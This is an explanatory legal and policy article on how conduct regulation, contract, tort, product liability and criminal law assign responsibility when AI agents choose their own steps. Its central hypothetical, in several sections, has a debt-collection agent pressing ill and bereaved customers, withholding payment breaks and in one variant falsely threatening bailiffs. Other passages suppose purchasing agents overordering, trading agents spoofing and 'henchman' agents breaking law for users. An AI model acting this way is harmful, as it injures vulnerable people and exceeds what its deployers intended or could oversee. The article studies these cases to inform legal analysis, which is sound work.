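# Regulating the conduct of people and firms that act through AI agents

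## What conduct regulation is, and what changes when software chooses the steps

Conduct regulation is the part of the law that sets duties about how people and firms behave and holds them to account when they breach those duties. A conduct rule applies whatever tool a person uses, so a trader may not deceive customers by letter, by telephone or through a website. Much of consumer law and financial services law works this way. A regulator sets the standard, supervises the firms it covers and penalises breaches.

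Conduct rules assume that the people in a firm know roughly what happens in its name and can stop it. AI agents weaken that assumption. An agent is an AI system that receives a goal from a person, plans the steps towards it and carries them out with little supervision, for example by sending messages, making payments or operating other software. When an agent does something that would breach the rules if an employee did it, someone has to decide whether the firm is responsible, and on what grounds. Lawmakers also have to decide whether an industry's own rules can replace binding ones, and how to write either kind before anyone knows what agents will do.

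### Four triggers for a rule

US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills have little in common beyond being called AI bills. They can usefully be sorted by trigger, the fact that makes a rule apply: somebody's conduct, a use of AI, a property of an AI model, or a characteristic of the company that develops it.

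Under the conduct rule in Utah's AI Policy Act, a firm that breaks the state's consumer protection law cannot defend itself by blaming its AI system (MultiState, *Three Approaches to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A use rule applies in a particular setting; a New Jersey bill, for example, covers automated hiring tools. The EU AI Act has a model rule, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A company rule might apply to any developer that spends more than a set sum on research.

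In May 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball made the case for conduct rules in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. He argued that existing law already codifies most of the behaviour society wants, and that standards of personal and commercial conduct change slowly. Uses of a general-purpose technology change fast, so a legislature that regulates by use has to anticipate every one. His example was the EU's ban on AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, which has exceptions for medical and safety purposes. OpenAI had just shown a model guessing a researcher's mood through a phone camera. Ball saw no obvious reason to forbid software from reading a pupil's face when a teacher may lawfully do so.

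The example is weaker than it looks, because a teacher's glance and a camera that scores every face all day are arguably different conduct, and a legislature may have reasons to treat the setting as special. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) supports that approach, recommending that regulation target use cases and impact. Ball's slogan that "murder is murder, theft is theft, and fraud is fraud" has a deeper problem. The law usually defines these offences partly by what a person intended or knew, and when software chose the act, there may be no person who had the required intent or knowledge.

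Ball later co-wrote the case for company rules for the narrower problem of new risks from the most advanced, or "frontier", AI systems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that model thresholds become outdated. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in a vetoed Californian bill. The EU's threshold has the same weakness because it stays fixed while the computing power that developers use for frontier training has doubled about every six months, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Use rules miss frontier dangers such as a tendency to deceive, which arises in training and which the user can rarely detect.

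Ball and Ramakrishnan focus on the company mainly because risk depends on everything the developer does, including how it guards its secrets, vets its staff and monitors the models it uses internally. They compare this to banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later. Companies at the frontier also change more slowly than their models do. The paper's sample trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that this rule would miss dangerous systems behind the frontier if the capability to build them spread, and that they have no very good answer to this.

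*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and put them into practice. These duties cover a developer's testing and precautions, but they do not settle whether a bank's agent treated a particular borrower properly. Conduct rules remain the obvious way to address that question.

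### Who knows what along the supply chain

Several organisations usually stand between the training of a model and the person it affects. The developer trains the underlying model. An integrator adapts it into a product for a particular use. The deployer, such as a bank or a shop, uses the agent in its own operations. The person affected had no part in producing the agent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this chain, but calls the integrator the "deployer" and the deployer the "user".

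Knowledge and control are spread unevenly along it:

- The developer knows the model's limits and the failures that its tests have revealed, and controls the training. It does not know how others will use the model.
- The integrator knows the sector and controls the product's instructions and safeguards. It is often smaller and less technically capable than the developer.
- The deployer understands its own business best. It chooses the goal and the data that the agent can reach, but it may be ignorant of weaknesses that others found earlier.
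- The person affected sees only the result.

Firms do not automatically pass information about risks down the chain. They may keep it confidential or not have noticed a risk they created, and some risks arise only when two firms' components are combined. System prompts, the standing instructions that an organisation adds to a model, are an example. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions but sees only those, although all the instructions together shape what the model does. Each firm can also control only the components it manages, according to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026). Predictably, firms then accept responsibility for their own components and may ignore harm elsewhere. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) connects this pattern with the older "many hands" problem.

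A deployer could demand the missing information by contract, but Reed and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, partly because suppliers will claim confidentiality and partly because the deployer has to know what to ask for.

### Solution autonomy and sub-goals

An ordinary program follows steps that a person wrote, whereas an agent is given a goal and chooses the steps itself. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) calls this freedom "solution autonomy" and distinguishes it from "goal autonomy", the ability to generate one's own goals. In the paper's account, a system has this kind of agency if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts its behaviour when that relationship changes. A self-driving car meets these conditions, but a thermostat does not, because it has no model of outcomes and cannot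 adapt.

Sub-goals are the intermediate aims that an agent sets for itself between the end and the individual act. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) breaks the process into four stages: interpreting the goal, dividing it into sub-goals, forming tasks and executing them. At the paper's lowest level of autonomy, the agent mainly executes tasks. As autonomy rises, it also takes over forming the tasks, then dividing the goal into sub-goals, and finally interpreting the goal. The human owns the goal at every level, but ownership means less at the top because the agent is also working out what the human's words require.

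*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision in which developers choose the extent to which an agent runs without user involvement. The paper distinguishes this from the range of tools the agent can use. An agent that can use only a calculator may run unattended all day and do little damage. The distinction matters for responsibility because a firm that cannot predict an agent's next step can often still limit what any step could do.

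### When knowledge and control come apart

The strongest general argument that agents unsettle conduct regulation comes from Reed and colleagues. They argue that regulation makes a firm responsible on the assumption that its people can predict the risks of its activity, take measures against them and explain any failure. Coherent accountability therefore requires the same party to have knowledge and control at the same time, a premise they take from the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor. Solution autonomy makes an agent's actions hard to foresee, and the deployer has less control because the agent acts without waiting for approval. The developer or integrator also has much of the remaining knowledge. So, they conclude, a duty that depends on the deployer's foresight "may become increasingly unworkable".

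Employers have always answered for unpredictable staff, but Reed and colleagues argue that agents are harder to predict than employees because they do not reason as people do. An agent may confuse correlation with cause or take risks that its deployer would refuse, and its explanation of a decision may not match how it reached that decision. Reed and colleagues still want the deployer to remain the primary responsible actor. Their argument is a legal analysis of four regulatory regimes, so it cannot establish how often agents surprise the firms that use them.

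An invented case makes the argument easier to test.

1. A lender buys a debt-collection agent from an integrator, which built the product on a developer's general-purpose model.
2. A manager instructs the agent to cut arrears by 15 per cent in three months. The agent can read customer notes, send messages and offer payment plans.
3. The agent divides the goal into parts, one of which is to rank customers by how likely they are to pay after another message.
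4. The notes reveal a pattern. Customers who have mentioned illness, bereavement or anxiety tend to pay sooner when the messages keep coming. The agent adopts the sub-goal of pressing these customers first.
5. It messages them several times a day and leaves out the offer of a payment break, which would delay the money. Arrears fall by 17 per cent. One customer pays and then cannot afford the rent.

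| Actor | What it intended | What it could foresee | What it could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A model useful for many tasks | That a model may pursue a target by means its user would reject, though not this lender's case | It could have trained the model against exploiting distress, but could not watch this agent at work |
| Integrator | A product that collects debts efficiently | That some debtors are ill or bereaved, though not what these notes contain | It could have capped the number of messages and kept health details out of the ranking |
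| Lender | Lower arrears | That hard collection targets put vulnerable customers at risk, though not the route from notes to ranking | It could have withheld the notes, required approval for new tactics, sampled the messages or switched the agent off |
| Customer | Nothing in the agent's design or use | Nothing before the messages came | The customer could only complain |

No one listed in the table intended the pressure, so a rule that punishes only deliberate exploitation would not apply to any of them, though it would cover a manager who gave the same order to human collectors.

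Foresight is less clear-cut because it depends on how narrowly the harm is described. Anyone in the trade could have predicted that a collector with a demanding target might pressure people who are easy to frighten, though no one could have predicted that this agent would find this pattern in these notes. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that excusing a developer because the exact causal path was novel misallocates responsibility. The article is about personal injury, but its reasoning also applies to the lender, which knew the general danger and held several of the controls. Ball reached a similar conclusion in *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* (2024), an openly speculative essay. In his account, users answer for their agents as they do for tools unless the model wildly exceeds the scope of its task, and collecting debts was clearly within that scope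 here.

The argument from knowledge and control would be much stronger if the developer's tests had shown that the model exploits signs of distress even when its instructions forbid this, and the developer had kept the results to itself. The lender could then write a sensible prohibition, rely on it and still fail to prevent the misconduct. It could still switch the model off, but it would lack the one fact that would have given it reason to check. The argument is therefore strongest for weaknesses peculiar to the model, and much weaker for familiar kinds of misconduct that happen to occur in a new way.

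### Duties of outcome, care and process

How much any of this matters to the lender depends on how the lawmaker framed its duty.

An outcome duty requires a firm to achieve a stated result, and a firm that fails is in breach whatever the reason. If the lender had to treat customers in difficulty fairly, it breached that duty regardless of the agent's reasoning. A duty of care requires reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Under that duty, the lender could argue about what it should have foreseen and whether checking a weekly sample of messages would have been enough. A process duty requires listed steps, such as testing, logging and human oversight. A lender that tested the agent, kept the logs and appointed an overseer might have complied in full even though the messages went out.

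Reed and colleagues argue that outcome duties, which seem to avoid the problem of foresight, are less strict in practice than on paper, because regulators issue guidance and tend to go easier on firms that follow it, notably in the UK. Under duties that depend on what a firm knew, a firm that monitors its agent closely collects evidence against itself, while one that barely looks can plead ignorance. Process duties avoid arguments about what the firm knew, but whether they prevent harm depends on how well the lawmaker or regulator predicted which steps would be needed.

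### The Collingridge dilemma

Lawmakers cannot easily make that prediction for a young technology. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the standard account of this problem in 1980. Early on, people can still change a technology but do not know its harmful effects well enough to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Economic models of when to regulate deal with the same trade-off.

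*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of several decades of mainly environmental and safety regulation, finds that the dilemma is real but that industrial democracies have often managed it. They did well where a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, and in civil aviation and nuclear power, where a small number of competent operators could build in layers of precaution. They struggled with diffuse, loosely defined capabilities and with risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation. AI agents seem to share features with both the successes and the failures. Their capabilities are about as diffuse as any, and there may be thousands of deployers, but there are few frontier developers, and many of the harms, such as bullying a debtor, are old.

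That last point favours conduct rules, which name the harm and require no forecast of the technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that because such forecasts are so unreliable, the law should adapt through general principles and court decisions, without early AI statutes. But waiting also has drawbacks. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

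According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge's remedies include keeping several options open, favouring decisions that people can later correct, and managing entrenchment before it sets in. He did not recommend waiting or trying to predict better. The lender faces a small version of the same problem. In the first month, it can switch the agent off and hand the accounts back to its staff. Two years later, if it has dismissed the staff and rebuilt its systems around the product, it can still switch the agent off, but it will have no staff to collect the debts.

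## Legal analysis: who answers for what an AI agent did

The lender in the debt-collection example never told its agent to press ill customers. A court or regulator has to connect the agent's messages to the lender before it can hold the lender to any duty, a step lawyers call attribution. No major legal system treats an AI agent as a legal person. An agent cannot pay damages or serve a sentence, so a person or firm has to answer in its place.

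Lawyers have five main ways to assign responsibility for what an AI agent did. They can treat the agent as a tool, compare it with an employee or a human representative, look for carelessness among the people around it, treat it as a defective product or, where an offence requires a guilty mind, look for a person who had one. An agent's freedom to set its own sub-goals complicates all five, though at different points and to very different degrees.

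### The agent as a tool

People who use tools answer for the results. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws for countries to adopt, applied this reasoning to software in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties to a contract have agreed on another procedure. If several people fit that description, courts following the accompanying guide would attribute the action to the person with the strongest link to it. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating limits and who benefited.

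A sub-goal hardly matters at the attribution stage. The user need not know about the system's individual operations, and an unexpected outcome alone is not a reason to deny attribution. The lender deployed the agent, set its target and kept the money, so on this reasoning the messages are attributable to the lender.

UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability, so even after an agent's action is attributed to the lender, courts must decide under other law whether the lender broke a rule. If that rule depends on what the lender knew or intended, treating the agent as a tool does not settle the matter, because a tool has no knowledge to attribute to the lender. UNCITRAL discussed a provision on this point. One suggestion was that the system's design and the circumstances in which a person uses it show that person's state of mind. UNCITRAL omitted the provision and left the question to judges.

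### Contracts that software makes

Contract law addressed automated dealing early. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without review by an individual. Under Ohio's version, which Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms* reproduces, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters had preset programs in mind, but in their official comments they foresaw software that acts autonomously and invited courts to read the definition accordingly.

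The Act also protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If the software gave no chance to correct the error, the individual can usually cancel the transaction by acting promptly. A firm whose own agent makes a very bad deal does not have this protection and generally has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

UNCITRAL offers countries an optional rule for that situation. Under article 8 of the Model Law, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

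- The firm to which the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the firm did not expect it.

Suppose a wholesaler tells its purchasing agent to keep the shelves full at the lowest cost. The agent adopts the sub-goal of locking in today's prices and orders forty years' supply of printer toner. The wholesaler could hardly have expected that, and a seller used to monthly orders should have noticed that something was wrong, so the seller cannot hold the wholesaler to the order. Had the order been for two years' supply, the seller might have taken it for shrewd buying, and the wholesaler would have to pay. The exception therefore covers only sub-goals that go absurdly wrong, although those that go moderately wrong are probably more common and certainly harder to spot.

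It also works less well when both sides use agents. If only software processes the toner order on the seller's side, a court has to work out what the seller "could reasonably be expected to have known" about it. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), but that dispute concerned trading programs with fixed rules. The programmer of an agent that chooses its own steps may know very little about any particular deal.

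Article 8, which covers unexpected actions, is optional because some UNCITRAL delegates thought a special rule unnecessary, and even undesirable if it interfered with national contract law. In a country that leaves it out, the default is still that a business bears the risk of its system's output, subject to that country's existing law. Article 10, which is not optional, bars a party from escaping the consequences of breaking a rule solely on the ground that it used an automated system.

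### The agent as an employee

Under vicarious liability, employers answer for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. English courts ask whether the relationship is employment or something close to it, and whether the wrong is closely connected with the worker's role. A human collector who wrongfully harassed sick debtors to meet a target would satisfy both tests.

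A vicarious liability claim over software fails at an earlier stage, because this liability transfers a wrong that some person has committed, and an AI agent is not a person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos that explains how English law applies to new technologies, took this view in a draft statement of January 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explained that an employer can still answer for an employee who uses AI negligently. The customer would have to find such an employee, perhaps the manager who set the target, whereas harassment by a human collector would have been enough by itself.

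Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes to keep the old distinctions but drop the requirement that the agent be a person. Courts would read the agent's log and classify the harmful step. If the log shows a chain of sub-goals from the human's instruction to the harm, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, who receives a goal and chooses the methods. People who hire contractors are not usually responsible for those methods, so responsibility would tend to fall on whoever built an agent with too few limits. If there is no such chain and the agent has substituted an aim of its own, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", who has abandoned the job for private purposes. The user's responsibility would then end, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

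In the lender's case, the log would show how the arrears target led, step by step, to the pressure on ill customers. The lender could then argue that it chose only the goal and that the integrator should pay. That seems wrong, because the lender also supplied the customer notes and decided not to check the messages. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) repeats the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that a rule tying liability to control lets an operator avoid liability by failing to exercise control.

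Yao has partial answers. A user who knowingly switches on an autonomous mode may bear more of the fault, and courts can hold missing logs against whoever was in charge of logging. But the comparison with contractors has another weakness. The law can reasonably excuse the client of a human contractor partly because the victim can sue the contractor. When the contractor is software, the victim needs a claim against the firm that built it, and negligence and product liability do not always provide one.

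### The agent as a legal representative

Agency law applies when a principal asks an agent to act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent agrees. The agent can commit the principal to contracts within the agent's authority. That authority extends to whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss says only that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for an overnight courier when cheaper services were available. Given the urgency and the lack of other instructions, the choice probably fell within the assistant's authority.

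An AI agent's sub-goal resembles an assistant's choice of courier, since both are unstated means to a stated end. But the legal test depends on what the assistant reasonably believed. No court has an accepted way to establish what an AI agent believed, and Kolt describes how to discover what such a system "knows" as an open scientific question.

Kolt nevertheless finds agency law useful for describing what can go wrong. His example is an AI agent told to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment. The instruction does not specify which customers the agent may target or how, so the agent has to use discretion. The agent may also have information that its user lacks, and it may serve the interests of the company that built it. It may create more agents to help, which a human agent generally cannot do without the principal's consent except in an emergency.

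Kolt argues that the traditional remedies fit AI agents badly. Bonuses and penalties work on people who care about money. Giving software its own financial interests would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent, and incentives would not fix the many failures that come from incompetence. Human supervision is expensive when the agent works faster than its supervisor can read, and an AI supervisor may fail in the same ways as the agent it watches. Kolt wants new ways to identify agents, log their activity and give outside auditors access. He would divide liability by considering who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

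Desai and Riedl object to treating software as a legal agent. Agency rests on mutual consent, and software cannot consent. Agency law disciplines agents with the threat of lawsuits and lost pay, which cannot deter a program. It also protects third parties, for example by making an agent personally liable on a contract if it concealed that it was acting for somebody else. Desai and Riedl criticize Kolt for concentrating on harm to the principal and neglecting third parties. They also fear that describing software as a representative will lead to legal personhood for software, which firms will then use to avoid liability. Air Canada made a similar argument when it suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal rejected it.

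The two articles agree more than this suggests. Kolt says he is not applying agency law directly to AI agents, and Desai and Riedl use it as a list of harms to avoid. The articles differ mainly over the remedy. Desai and Riedl rely heavily on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed channels through which one program makes requests of another. A shop's API can reject an order that exceeds a limit, whatever the agent was trying to do. They would also train agents to observe duties of loyalty and avoid conflicts of interest.

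Their approach handles some sub-goals well. An integrator could build a message cap or a block on health notes into an API, and the agent could not bypass either. But an API limits what an agent does, and the misconduct in the lender's case lay largely in why the agent chose particular customers. Each message on its own was an ordinary reminder to someone who owed money. Training the agent to be loyal would not have helped the customers either, because it was already too loyal to the lender.

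### Negligence and foreseeability

Negligence claims are brought against the people around an AI agent, so they avoid questions about the agent's own legal status. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, extends this to a principal who is careless in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Kolt thinks a comparable rule could apply to the firms that design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

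Harm is harder to foresee when an AI agent forms novel sub-goals, but whether a court finds it foreseeable depends largely, as in the lender's case, on how narrowly the court describes it. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was burned in an explosion that nobody could have predicted. The House of Lords still held the defendants liable, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps unattended near children.

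Yao accepts that courts can describe the danger generally enough to establish a duty, but doubts that this helps divide fault between several firms, because almost everyone in the supply chain could foresee that an agent might do something harmful. Kolt goes further and questions whether a foreseeability requirement suits systems whose behaviour is hard to predict.

The customer in the example faces another obstacle, which is not specific to AI. English courts readily award damages in negligence for physical injury and damaged property, but they are much more reluctant to do so for distress or purely financial loss. If a careless lender's agent presses a customer for money and the customer then cannot pay the rent, the customer may have no claim in negligence. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 may be more useful. It covers a course of conduct that a person knows or ought to know amounts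 to harassment. "Ought to know" is an objective test, so the customer does not have to show that a manager realised what the agent was doing. Courts can award damages under the Act for both anxiety and financial loss. In 2009 the Court of Appeal refused to throw out a harassment claim over British Gas's computer-generated demands.

### What the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded

The Taskforce expects existing English law to be able to resolve most of these disputes. Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately and does not address regulatory duties or crime. The draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, this meant that the output is hard to predict from the input, the reasoning is opaque and the user has limited control. That description fits an agent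 with solution autonomy fairly well.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce replaced its draft legal statement on AI harms with a final version on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) found the position largely unchanged but noted several additions, two of which could matter a great deal for agents. One concerns non-delegable duties, which a firm cannot discharge by handing the work to somebody else, so a firm that owes such a duty cannot escape liability by blaming its supplier. Another concerns material contribution, a doctrine that can help claimants who can show that a breach contributed to their harm but not that the harm would have been avoided without it. Claimants harmed by an agent may be in that position, because they may never be able to prove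 what the agent would have done if one firm in the chain had been more careful.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that, under the final statement, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes in autonomous mode. But Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. These positions are compatible if one firm trains the model and another designs the autonomous product. In the lender's case, the integrator sold software that collects debts by itself and could foresee how it might go wrong, while the developer knew nothing about debt. When a developer sells its own finished agent for general use, the two positions conflict, and a court will have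 to choose between them.

The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, so it may influence a court before any judge has heard a difficult case about an agent. Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain* reports that the Taskforce also identified areas of uncertainty that need government action.

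### California's bar on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to the whole supply chain, so the developer, the integrator and the lender would all lose this defence.

The statute expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. It creates no new duty, and the claimant still has to prove every element of the case. In a California court, the lender could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's tactic, or that the integrator should have capped the number of messages.

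These permitted arguments rely on much the same facts as the forbidden one. The best evidence that an agent's path was unforeseeable is that the agent took it unexpectedly. The statute probably matters most for causation, where a defendant might otherwise argue that the agent acted independently and broke the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm, as a stranger's deliberate crime sometimes does. Yao similarly reads AB 316 as rejecting autonomy as a complete excuse but leaving open how courts should divide responsibility between user and developer.

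### Product liability in the European Union

Product liability is strict, so the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly includes software and therefore AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

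A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. It can be unclear whether an agent that adopts an unexpected sub-goal is defective under this test, because it may be working exactly as its maker designed it. The legislators anticipated this problem and required courts to consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. A recital (an explanatory passage that guides interpretation) also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Arguing that the agent's behaviour was unexpected helps a defendant less under this route than under any other.

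Courts can also ease the claimant's burden of proof. They can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions.

Under the directive, individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss or discrimination alone. If the lender's messages caused a customer to develop clinical depression, that customer could sue the integrator as manufacturer, and possibly the developer as the maker of a defective component, but a customer who only ended up short of rent could not. Most breaches of consumer and financial conduct rules cost people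 money, so the EU's strictest liability rule does little to help enforce them.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have covered some of these cases. It would have kept national fault rules but made them easier for claimants to use. If a claimant proved that the lender had breached a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage, and that the agent's output had caused the damage, the court would have presumed that the breach influenced the output, provided this was reasonably likely. This would have spared the claimant the hardest step, which is explaining how a failure of supervision led the agent to adopt a particular sub-goal. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claimants who suffer financial loss therefore depend on national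 law, which varies between member states.

### Offences that require intent or knowledge

Criminal law has the most difficulty with agents, because most serious offences require both a forbidden act and a state of mind. Suppose the lender's agent finds that debtors pay faster when it falsely tells them that bailiffs will arrive the next morning. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a false representation is a crime only if the person who makes it is dishonest, knows that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intends to make a gain or cause a loss. The agent made the statement and the lender received the money, but no human knew about the lie.

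Existing doctrine covers a manager who intends the deception. A person who commits a crime through an innocent intermediary, such as a child or an unwitting courier, is as guilty as someone who acts directly, and the same is surely true of a manager who instructs software to deceive customers. The law has a gap when the agent itself adopts deception as a step towards its assigned goal. Rules on corporate crime do not close this gap. US courts can convict a company based on an employee's state of mind, and English courts look to its directing minds or, for many offences, its senior managers. Both approaches require a human being with the necessary intent. Even the UK offence of failing to prevent fraud, which applies to large organisations and has been in force since September 2025, requires that an associated person has committed a fraud.

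Lesser mental states fill part of the gap. In US law, a person who consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk is reckless, and courts treat deliberate blindness as knowledge. Neither standard is likely to apply to a lender that had no warning. Once managers have read complaints about imaginary bailiffs, they can no longer plead ignorance if they leave the agent running. The gap is therefore widest for an agent's first offence and narrows as managers see more evidence.

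The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin have suggested a more direct solution, which is to presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Desai and Riedl object that such language leads readers to credit software with human abilities. They add that Ayres and Balkin themselves accept that programs have no intentions and that the real issue is which people to hold responsible. The presumption is defensible in a civil case, where it amounts to an objective standard of conduct. It is much harder to justify in a criminal trial, since it would let a court punish people for an intention nobody had.

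Legislators can instead define the wrong by its effect, as the EU does with market manipulation. Its Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and this applies whether a person or an AI agent devised the tactic. US law, by contrast, forbids "spoofing", which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before execution. If a trading agent develops this tactic by itself, prosecutors have to find a human who intended the cancellation.

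### Agents that refuse to break the law

All of these approaches hold a human or a firm responsible, usually after the harm has occurred. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose intervening earlier by imposing legal duties directly on AI agents and requiring developers to design agents that obey them. An agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break the law on the user's behalf. It would have duties but no rights, so it would not become a legal person.

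"Law-Following AI" warns about the alternative, an "AI henchman" that treats the law only as a risk to its user. A henchman may obey the law most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit, but it will break the law whenever the expected benefit to its user is large enough. Liability alone may not deter this. The paper's main example is government, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. A department staffed by henchmen would carry out unlawful orders that a human official might refuse.

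O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal for law-following AI concerns future agents that can match human experts at any task on a computer. They argue for it most firmly in government and other high-stakes settings. They do not expect agents to obey every law. They give priority to central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law, and would sometimes allow an agent to take an action that might turn out to be illegal. For enforcement, they suggest liability and fines and, in some high-stakes settings, requiring proof that an agent is law-following before it is deployed.

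For conduct regulation, the attraction is that the agent can refuse as soon as it forms an unlawful sub-goal. An agent that recognised the pressure on ill customers as harassment would discard the tactic before sending a message, even if the lender had never thought to forbid it. But it might not recognise the harassment, because much of the law is vague. Earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into code, and doubted that anyone could. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that current models can read and reason about ordinary legal language. That removes the need for translation, but the agent must still judge unclear cases. A collector may remind a debtor to pay, but at some number of reminders the conduct becomes harassment, and no statute sets the number. An agent that refuses whenever the answer is unclear would be useless for collecting debts, and one that proceeds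 whenever it has a respectable argument would sometimes harass debtors.

Laws can also conflict. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with certain US sanctions on Iran and Cuba. An agent that handles payments for the European subsidiary of an American group may be unable to obey both sets of laws, and an instruction to follow the law does not specify which to break. Human managers in that position take advice, apply for exemptions or quietly withdraw from the business for commercial reasons. A designer would have to decide which of these an agent may do.

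Deciding who interprets the law is harder still. If the developer settles doubtful points in training, one company's reading governs every copy of the agent, in every firm that uses it. Ordinarily, people act on competing interpretations, somebody sues and a court decides. If the agent refuses to act, no case arises in which a judge might find the act lawful. Letting users overrule the agent would let them test the law again, but it would also let anyone who claims to have a legal argument use the agent to break the law. In government, where the proposal matters most, the body that issues an order often has its own lawyers to certify that the order is legal. An agent that defers to those lawyers offers little protection against illegal orders, but if it judges legality for itself, it takes over part of a court's job.

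### Inconsistent rules and untested predictions

Legal analysis compares rules and tests them on cases, and it is good at exposing inconsistent results. If a lender's AI agent lies about bailiffs, a court considering a repayment contract can treat the lie as the lender's own statement, yet there can be no fraud because nobody knew about the lie. A customer injured by a defective agent can sue its maker without proving carelessness, but a customer who lost the rent money because of the defect cannot. A legislature can find and fix such inconsistencies without waiting for data.

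Many of the arguments for particular rules, however, are predictions about behaviour. Oliver's warning assumes that operators would supervise their agents less to escape liability. Kolt suggests that a higher standard of care for specialised agents could drive well-resourced developers out of that market and leave it to weaker firms. Yao's proposed standard requires an agent to obtain confirmation before any high-risk step, which helps only if users read the request before they approve it. All three predictions are plausible, and a lawyer can show that a rule would reward the behaviour, but someone has to observe firms and users to learn how many would behave that way.

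## Regulators' reviews and surveys: how UK conduct regimes cope with AI agents

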